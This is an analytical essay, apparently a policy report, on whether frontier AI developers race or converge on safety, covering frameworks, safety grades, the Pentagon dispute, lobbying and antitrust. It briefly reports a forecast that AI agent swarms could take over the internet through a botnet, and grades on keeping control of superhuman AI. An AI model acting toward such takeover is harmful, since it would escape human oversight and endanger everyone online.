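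The models also mostly treat safety as something that slows a developer down, but some kinds of safety win customers. In the model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), competition makes firms that build on another company's AI invest more in safety than would be best for their joint profits, although it also leaves them with less money to invest. Like the earlier evidence for a race to the top, this result is much weaker evidence about harm to strangers than about faults that customers notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI that makes fake sexual images of real people, where the company may lose nothing even though the victims are harmed.

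Harm to people outside the companies matters most in a catastrophe. Gan's developers consider only the loss of their own business, and even Gan's common rule is based only on the three companies' losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would find it easier to pace themselves and would race in fewer circumstances.

A small extension of Gan's model suggests how much difference this could make. In the model, a racing developer accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the danger by 8.3 percent, 33 times the reduction required under the common rule. If every developer thought a catastrophe was 33 times as bad as losing its own business, the two thresholds would be about equal, and developers would slow to the pace of the common rule without being required to. Anyone who seriously believes that AI could kill everybody should think that outcome far more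 than 33 times as bad as one company's bankruptcy. If the model is roughly right, developers that race this hard either don't believe the warnings, don't act on them, or have some further reason to race.

A cautious developer that cares about other people may also care more about winning, because it thinks its rival would be careless. Suppose it believes that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if it wins and 40 percent if its rival does, and that each is equally likely to win. The overall chance is then 30 percent. Racing could raise the developer's odds of winning to 70 percent. If racing also made either winner's AI 5 percentage points more dangerous, the overall chance would rise to 31 percent, and the developer should hold back. If it added only 3 points, the overall chance would fall to 29 percent, and the developer should race.

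Here, concern about the danger makes the developer race, so Amodei's sincerity doesn't show whether he will race or hold back. The important questions are how much more careful Anthropic really is than its rivals and how much danger its racing adds. A rival may also sincerely believe that it is the careful one. If so, it will make the same calculation and race too. The odds of arriving first will then return to even, but the extra danger will remain.

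## Whether developers are converging in what they do

In most of the race models, developers are identical. Real companies publish policies, sign or refuse contracts and release AI models on known dates, so outsiders can check how alike the companies are. Convergence means that a difference shrinks over time, so two companies that behave alike today have converged only if they once behaved less alike.

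### What would count, and what could mislead

If developers are converging, experts' ratings of their safety should move closer together, and their safety frameworks should come to contain the same promises and exceptions. Companies with different reputations should also make the same choice when caution would lose them a lot of money or a government's goodwill. These choices are the best evidence, because a company gives up almost nothing by publishing a promise, but they are rare and seldom happen twice under the same conditions.

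The direction of any change matters too. Suppose one company scores 3 for safety and another scores 1. The gap closes whether both end at 3 or both end at 1. If the careless company rises to 3, that supports Anthropic's hope for a race to the top. If the careful company falls to 1, that supports the view that both camps respond to the same incentives, because competition would be overriding what the careful company's leaders believe.

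A new law can make developers look as if they are converging, because companies that obey the same law will resemble each other regardless of how competition affects them. California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and Anthropic has a similar document. Developers may also respond independently to the same event. For example, if a new model turns out to be very good at breaking into computers, every developer may tighten its safeguards in the same month.

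Timing helps to separate these causes. Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024, the third frontier developer to do so, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment. None of those laws was in force yet, so legal compliance doesn't explain the early spread of frameworks from Anthropic to its rivals, though it may explain some later revisions.

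### What a safety index can show

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, publishes grades for AI companies about twice a year. For the latest edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts looked at evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and gave each company a letter grade in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six results.

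The 2024 grades below come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The last column shows the averages on which the letter grades are based.

| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C (2.01) |
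| Meta | F | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D+ or lower | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Between 2024 and the end of 2025, the leading developers' grades rose and moved closer together. Anthropic's grade rose slightly, while OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rose by more, and OpenAI caught up with Anthropic. Meta's grade rose above failing.

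The next half-year is harder to read from the letters alone, because each letter covers a range. A C+ runs from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and a D- from 0.7 to just under 1.0. In Winter 2025 the best grade was a C+ and the worst a D-, so the gap between the top and bottom companies must have been less than 2.0 points, assuming the same grade boundaries. By Summer 2026 the gap among the same eight companies was 2.66 minus 0.47, or 2.19. The field as a whole had therefore spread out. (Counting Mistral makes the gap 2.33, but that happened because the institute added a company, not because anyone's conduct changed.)

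Anthropic and Meta are the more interesting pair for the two-camp picture. Their Winter 2025 grades imply a gap of between 1.0 and 1.7 points. The gap was 1.34 points in Summer 2026, so it could have widened or narrowed. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C may also have been smaller than it looks, since the company missed a C+ by 0.02 points.

The averages also obscure how much the gap between the leaders varies by area. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment. For governance, which includes how a company treats whistleblowers, they got a B, a C and a C- respectively. In existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than people, the best grade was a D+ and six companies failed. Grades in this area had changed little from six months earlier, when Fortune (2025) reported only Ds and Fs.

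Some of the movement comes from how the index is designed. Experts grade companies on 37 items. One is whether a company returned the institute's questionnaire, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not. Another is whether a company endorsed the 2025 statement against superintelligence that Tegmark promoted, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute as well as for being careless. The institute also added items on safety incidents and military use. It admits that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell a secretive company from an unsafe one.

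The experts' most important finding, barely reflected in the grades, was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. One of the experts, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accused companies of now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute. Yet Anthropic kept its C+ in the same half-year that it dropped its promise. A company's average grade can stay about the same when it gives up a commitment but gains marks for openness.

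### What each framework allows when a rival moves ahead

A developer that promises to be careful whatever its rivals do risks losing ground to them. All three leading developers now qualify that promise, and Anthropic did so before OpenAI. As GovAI recounts, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to cases where any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise to pause was unconditional.

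OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards against a severe danger, such as help with biological weapons, if another developer builds or releases a comparable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasons that a rival's unsafe system raises the danger everyone already faces, and that its own safeguards have a limited effect on that danger. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), includes the line that critics picked out and lists the conditions in the next sentence.

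Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind considers rivals in its ordinary decision about whether a model is safe enough to release, rather than through a special procedure. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company may conclude that its own model adds little risk. It may also treat its protection against theft as adequate if that protection matches what other developers apply to similar models. The framework adds that some safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", and an earlier version made the same point.

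Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy started from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker promises and will do more if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a delay in two situations, and only for models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until it is at least as safe as they are.

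This leaves out a rival that is both close behind and careless, which is the situation a race is most likely to produce. In later revisions Anthropic clarified that it may still pause in other cases, and by July 2026 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a statement that the company would "strongly consider" doing so. Nobody could show that the company had broken this statement of intent.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It admitted that this had not yet happened. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI describes another reason that has less to do with rivals. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold,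 because doing so could force it to add very costly safeguards or even to pause.

Anthropic has changed its policy's rules close to the deadline for meeting them. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, from the threats that its next security standard had to cover, and it put that standard into effect the same month. Anthropic calls this a minor revision and argues, plausibly, that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and hardly at all from a few thieves. But outsiders can't easily tell an honest correction from a convenient one when the company that must meet a standard also writes it.

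The three frameworks allow different responses if a rival releases a model that has almost no safeguards and helps people with a basic science degree make a known biological weapon. Anthropic has made the firmest promise on this danger, which is to maintain or improve its present protections whatever rivals do. OpenAI could lower its protections, but would have to say so and keep them stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind could count the rival's model as a reason to accept more risk from its own, and the clause that allows this doesn't require an announcement.

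The companies' promises differ when a careless rival is close to building AI that can do most AI research by itself. OpenAI still requires safeguards during development for models that could create wholly new kinds of severe danger, although it may lower them to just above the rival's. Google DeepMind still requires the risk to be acceptable before it releases such a model or uses it in risky ways internally, but not before it continues development. Anthropic has the most cautious reputation, but in this case it has made the weakest promise to stop. It promises to monitor its own work closely and publish a report on the danger, but not to wait.

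All three frameworks now rest partly on the idea that one developer's restraint achieves little if others don't show it too, and critics of the two-camp picture agree. Even if this is true of each company separately, the outcome can be bad if they all act on it. If six developers adopted OpenAI's clause and a seventh released a dangerous model with poor safeguards, each of the six could reason that lowering its own safeguards added little risk. All six could end up with safeguards only slightly better than the seventh's. Attackers would then have seven poorly protected models to choose from, and withdrawing the seventh developer's model would no longer solve the problem. OpenAI's condition about overall risk prevents this only if the company considers that others may be making the same calculation.

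Anthropic's policy has a clause that works in the opposite direction. If a competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. GovAI wants other companies to copy this clause. If they did, safeguards would spread from one company to the rest when they were cheap to match, but might not when they were expensive.

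Promises about future models have weakened most. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision raised the level of security it recommends for models that criminals could misuse, and the outside assessment judged the framework better overall, though still weak on governance. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it. This worrying conclusion is fair with respect to the promises about future models.

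How much a weaker promise matters depends on whether the company would have kept the stronger one. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every such commitment worthless. GovAI's researchers were less troubled, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If they were right, Anthropic's intentions had been close to its rivals' for some time before its written policy moved closer to theirs in February 2026. Only a case in which caution required a sacrifice could show whether they were right.

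### The Pentagon's terms

Such a case was already under way when the new policy took effect. Anthropic's military contracts contained limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the new terms, and that Anthropic refused on the 26th to drop the two limits. The company stood to lose a $200 million contract, according to Tom's Hardware. Scientific American quotes a senior official who had already threatened to make it "pay a price".

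Anthropic's objections were narrow. In its statement, it called partly autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and accepted that fully autonomous ones might become so. It argued that today's models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person, and offered to help improve them. On surveillance, it worried that AI can assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a complete picture of anyone's life. According to DW, the Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance. If that is true, the two sides disagreed less about what the military would do than about whether a supplier may set limits that the law does not.

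Within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics thought the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. Goldman reported that Amodei called OpenAI's account of the deal "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked.

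Hegseth responded to Anthropic's refusal by formally declaring Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with opposite results. In August a Californian judge found that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the military considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon continue to bar Claude from Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain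 risk*).

Anthropic could bear the loss of the contract. Goldman reports that in early March the company's sales were running at more than $19 billion a year, and the contract's $200 million was about 1 percent of that. Claude also rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the refusal. But Amodei could not have known on 26 February how customers would react, and the designation also affected contractors who used Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The refusal shows that Anthropic will accept a serious and uncertain loss to keep a limit, but not that it would accept losing its place among the leading developers.

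The best evidence that the leading developers still differ is that Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same military customer in the same week and chose different limits. The episode is also evidence that they have converged on the larger question of whether to work for the military at all, since both were willing to. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. During the dispute, American forces were using a targeting system that included Claude in their campaign against Iran. The institute's experts criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements".

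### Claude Mythos

Anthropic's other costly choice was to delay the public release of Claude Mythos, which it limited to selected partners in April 2026. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and web browser. According to the Future of Life Institute, it could write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, in June, with safeguards that passed sensitive cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

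Anthropic's February framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI, and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks both include one for cyberattacks. Anyone comparing only the three frameworks would have expected a delay over hacking from either of those two companies before Anthropic. A framework can therefore understate a company's caution as well as overstate it, and similar frameworks are weak evidence of similar conduct.

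Anthropic was ahead when it made this choice. To learn whether developers differ here, one would have to see what OpenAI or Google did with an equally capable hacking model while free to choose. The US government restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. Such outside pressure can make two companies look alike, so later limits on OpenAI's releases are weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done by itself.

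### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

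The two accounts may both be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing what he believes his job requires, and a company can enforce that rule for reasons unrelated to safety and still frighten his remaining colleagues. The messages to METR and the investigation's findings would help establish how serious the breach was. It would also help to know whether OpenAI punishes similar breaches that have nothing to do with safety.

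The case is weak evidence either way about convergence without a similar one at another company to compare it with. On paper, the companies differ somewhat. Anthropic's policy rules out agreements that stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, while the Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement not to disparage the company. But Anthropic also has confidential information to protect, and nobody knows how it would respond if three of its researchers shared some with an evaluator in a way it disliked. Amodei's plan to put evaluators inside AI companies would make the answer matter more, since staff would talk to outsiders every day.

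### Before and after the calls to slow down

By the time Amodei, Altman and Musk spoke in favour of a slower pace in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI already had a record of issuing warnings while they expanded. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* describes two weeks in June in which both companies published proposals for slowing AI down and both filed confidential papers to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed on 1 June, about a week after it raised $65 billion from investors, and OpenAI followed on 8 June. Anthropic also released Fable 5 and raised its weekly limits for paying users of its coding tool by half, while OpenAI offered business customers two months of its own coding tool for free. (OpenAI's newest model at the time, GPT-5.5, had come out in late April.)

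Two companies with supposedly competing doctrines were doing much the same things in the same two weeks. The Next Web suggests that their warnings may be a kind of insurance for their reputations, since the companies lose nothing by publishing them. The companies may also be sincere. Both had said that they would slow down only if others did, and the Future of Life Institute points out that neither had agreed to move first. Until an agreement exists, a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down but refuses to do so alone will behave exactly like a cynical one, so the events of June don't show which explanation is right.

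Releases did not slow in the autumn. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI moved from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 between September and November. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). These releases are limited evidence of how developers acted in the autumn, because much of the work on a model released in November may have happened before September.

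Spending did not slow either. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it related to AI. They had spent about $410 billion the year before. Companies set such budgets and sign data centre leases long in advance, so a change of mind in September would hardly have affected spending by the end of the year. Share sales are easier to postpone, and Anthropic was still preparing its sale when Amodei published his essay.

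The clearest sign of slowing is Anthropic's decision, made after the calls, to delay its next training run by at least six weeks. That is a long time when a rival can release four models in seven weeks. The delay is also a good test of the race to the top. If OpenAI and Google adopt similar delays before any law requires them, the developers will have converged on a more cautious practice that costs them money. If they don't, and Anthropic shortens its own delay because a competitor is catching up, it will have abandoned its restraint as it did its promise to pause.

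The table sorts the evidence by direction. A shared practice counts as convergence only if the companies used to differ or used to be stricter.

| Measure | Direction | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety grades of the three leaders, 2024 to 2025 | Convergence up | OpenAI and Google DeepMind rose towards Anthropic |
| Safety grades of all companies, late 2025 to mid-2026 | Continued difference, wider than before | The gap among the same eight companies grew to 2.19 points |
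| Publishing a safety framework | Convergence up | Rivals followed Anthropic before laws required it; later revisions partly reflect the law |
| Promises to pause alone | Convergence down | Four developers weakened or dropped them |
| Exceptions for careless rivals | Convergence down | All three leaders take rivals' conduct into account, under different conditions |
| Willingness to work for the military | Convergence down, if a ban is the safer policy | Four developers reversed earlier bans |
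| Accepting the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms | Continued difference | Anthropic refused and paid a penalty; OpenAI made a deal |
| Holding back a dangerous model by choice | Difference not fairly tested | Anthropic delayed Mythos while it was ahead |
| Treatment of safety staff who talk to outsiders | Unclear | OpenAI dismissed three researchers; no comparable case at Anthropic |
| Pace of releases after September 2026 | Alike, with no visible slowing | All three leaders released new models by late November |
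| Delaying the next training run | Difference, unless rivals follow | Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks |

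## What rules developers ask for and what they spend on politics

A developer that will not slow down alone can still ask the government to slow everyone down. Legislators can mostly ignore the difference between the two camps if both ask for the same law, but if each camp spends money to defeat bills the other supports, that suggests the camps at least believe the difference matters.

### Amodei's three steps

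The essay in which Amodei called for pacing in September 2026 does not propose to halt training. It asks companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have done so. He expected that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

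1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives a team of outsiders the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
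3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach similar agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they get badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. The same day, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, repeated two of the company's older requests for limits on chip sales to China and a government test that can block a model.

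By November, Amodei had turned much of this into five principles for a federal law. Mowshowitz lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Amodei now wanted the law to require all of Anthropic's main competitors to do what had begun as a voluntary step for Anthropic.

### Who agreed, and to what

Several of Amodei's rivals endorsed the essay within a day, but most of them endorsed its conclusion and left its terms alone.

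Altman went furthest, writing that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI had already said in August that it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. But admitting evaluators does not commit OpenAI to a limit on how fast it develops models. On 21 September the company called for international technical standards led by the United States, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Such standards can cover how developers test a model without limiting how soon they build the next one.

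Musk wrote "Dario is right" but did not agree to any terms. Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres, which gives him a reason to maintain a good relationship with Amodei. It also gives him less reason to want a slowdown, because Anthropic may rent less computing power if it trains fewer models.

Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also said yes that weekend, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Hassabis and Amodei's agreement on testing goes beyond that endorsement. In an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei supported Hassabis's proposed standards body and compared it to FINRA, through which American brokerage firms police themselves under government supervision. They still differ over who should have final authority, because Amodei wants the government itself to be able to stop a release.

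Unlike Musk, Sacks engaged with the terms and rejected both the antitrust waiver and the approval process. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Huang had dissented two days before the essay came out.

### What the employees asked for

In July, before any of these replies, employees of the same companies had made a more modest request. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but they wanted the option because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to do it together. One published version had 1,171 signatures, and the think tank IFP later put the number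 above 1,300.

This wording helps explain why people from both camps signed the statement. It suits people who think a slowdown is urgent as well as those who only want to be able to slow down in an emergency. Amodei and Jack Clark signed it, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The signers' personal comments show the range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

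The signatures are good evidence that senior technical staff in both camps see the same collective problem, but weak evidence of what Meta or OpenAI will lobby for, since chief scientists do not usually decide that.

### Why rivals may not simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably each decide independently to delay their next models without breaking this law, but if they promised each other to do so, customers would lose the benefit of competition and the companies might end up in court.

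An agreement between developers to slow down may break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. Courts judge many agreements by a "rule of reason", under which they ask whether the agreement helps or harms competition, and safety is a different kind of benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court replied, in effect, that competitors may not justify a restraint by arguing that competition is harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making almost the same argument.

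An antitrust expert raised this case when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked a panel whether AI companies need special protection. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can already tell companies, in a business review letter, whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the whole approach was wrong and preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they were not driven by safety. A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

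Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. According to Constantin, he wanted governments only to permit the talks, not to join them. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or for legislation. The following day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The two positions are compatible if the companies were discussing how to test models or share warnings, which carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to limit output. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Mills describes a narrow bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would protect developers when they share information about threats, though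 it is not clear that it would protect an agreement on the pace of development.

Critics see the request as a grab for market power. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Law360 article describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, which is more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. The text of the companies' request would show whether Amodei understated it or the administration exaggerated it.

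On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) explains that the case rests almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's reply as acceptance and Lehane's remark as confirmation. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver proves the companies knew the legal risk, and that their going ahead without one proves intent. They don't claim that the safety worries are fake. They want an injunction and three times their damages.

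The suit has two weak points. People can agree that a slowdown would be good without promising each other to slow down, and Musk's three words are weak evidence of a contract. The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something, which is difficult because the leading developers kept releasing models through November. Anthropic's six-week training delay is closest to the conduct they describe, but it happened later and Anthropic presented it as its own decision. If the plaintiffs won anyway, developers would have a strong reason to avoid even discussing a common limit, and anyone who wanted one would have to get it from Congress.

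### Positions on actual bills

Developers have disagreed most about laws that could cost them a lot. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them if they caused or threatened serious harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, while Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, a position Amodei now describes as "ambivalent". Newsom vetoed the bill.

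Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI had wanted California to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with its own, and it welcomed the law once Newsom had signed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, and both companies publicly supported it. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore moved closer together as the laws became milder. But they converged on disclosure, which both were already practising, and this doesn't show that they would agree on a law that could stop a product launch.

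OpenAI and Anthropic also started far apart on whether federal law should override state law. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state rules. That year Amodei publicly fought an attempt to block state laws without replacing them with a federal law. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic accepted a "surgical" override, limited to the safety functions that a federal law covered. In November Amodei asked for a federal law that would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed. If Congress required a 60-day wait before a new model could improve its successor, and California wanted 120 days, the federal rule would probably displace California's under the June proposal, but California could probably keep its longer wait under the November one.

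Two companies could both support "mandatory testing" when one means a test that can keep a model off the market and the other means a short delay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, examines a framework that requires a government evaluation before release but doesn't let the evaluator block a model. If the evaluator misses a deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. The strength of such a test is limited by the agency's staff and equipment.

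### Campaign money

The camps also spent money to elect different candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Joe Lonsdale. Leading the Future supported a single national framework instead of separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. By January 2026 it reported having raised $125 million. Meta set up its own funds, and *The New York Times* reported in February that the company was preparing to spend $65 million, mainly on state politicians.

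That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, run it. On these early figures, Leading the Future and Meta together had more than nine times as much as Anthropic gave, although Public First Action also sought money from other donors.

The pro-safety groups, the smaller side, seem to have got more for their money. After the November elections, the newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that these groups had done well and the industry's groups poorly, but that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so a fund could do well by backing candidates who would have won without it.

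Few donors would spend $125 million to prevent laws they expected to make no difference, so the money is evidence that the two sides want different rules, or at least different people writing them. It is less clear that the spending divides companies into cautious and aggressive camps. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own money, not the company's, to a group that opposed Bores. Months later Altman, its chief executive, posted in support of Amodei's call for a slower pace. Anyone trying to predict OpenAI's lobbying would have to decide whether Brockman's donations or Altman's posts were the better guide.

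### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle, whose terms Andreessen borrowed, introduced the model in 1983 to explain why some regulations last. His example was a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support the ban because they think Sunday drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The two groups need not meet or like each other. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers have a lasting financial interest in keeping it.

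Yandle's model is most useful for examining the form of a rule. Bootleggers want a ban on legal sales, but they don't want it to stop people from drinking. Anyone who alleges regulatory capture should therefore test the charge against each proposal separately, asking whom it would bind, what it would cost its sponsor and whether it would keep smaller firms out. One person can support a rule both on principle, like the Baptists, and for profit, like the bootleggers, and Amodei may well do so.

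| Proposal | Main supporters | Whom it would bind | Cost to the supporters | Effect on smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans (SB 53, RAISE) | Anthropic; later OpenAI | Mostly the largest developers | Low, since they already publish them | Small |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI | Frontier developers | Loss of secrecy, possible bad publicity | Small if limited to the frontier |
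| Test with power to block | Anthropic | Developers of the most capable models | Potentially very high | Small until a challenger nears the frontier |
| Wait before AI improves AI | Anthropic | Frontier developers | High for a leader | Depends on whether followers must wait |
| Antitrust waiver | Anthropic | Nobody | None | Harmful if large firms make deals without them |
| Override of state law with no federal rule | Many investors and developers | State governments | None | Saves them money too |

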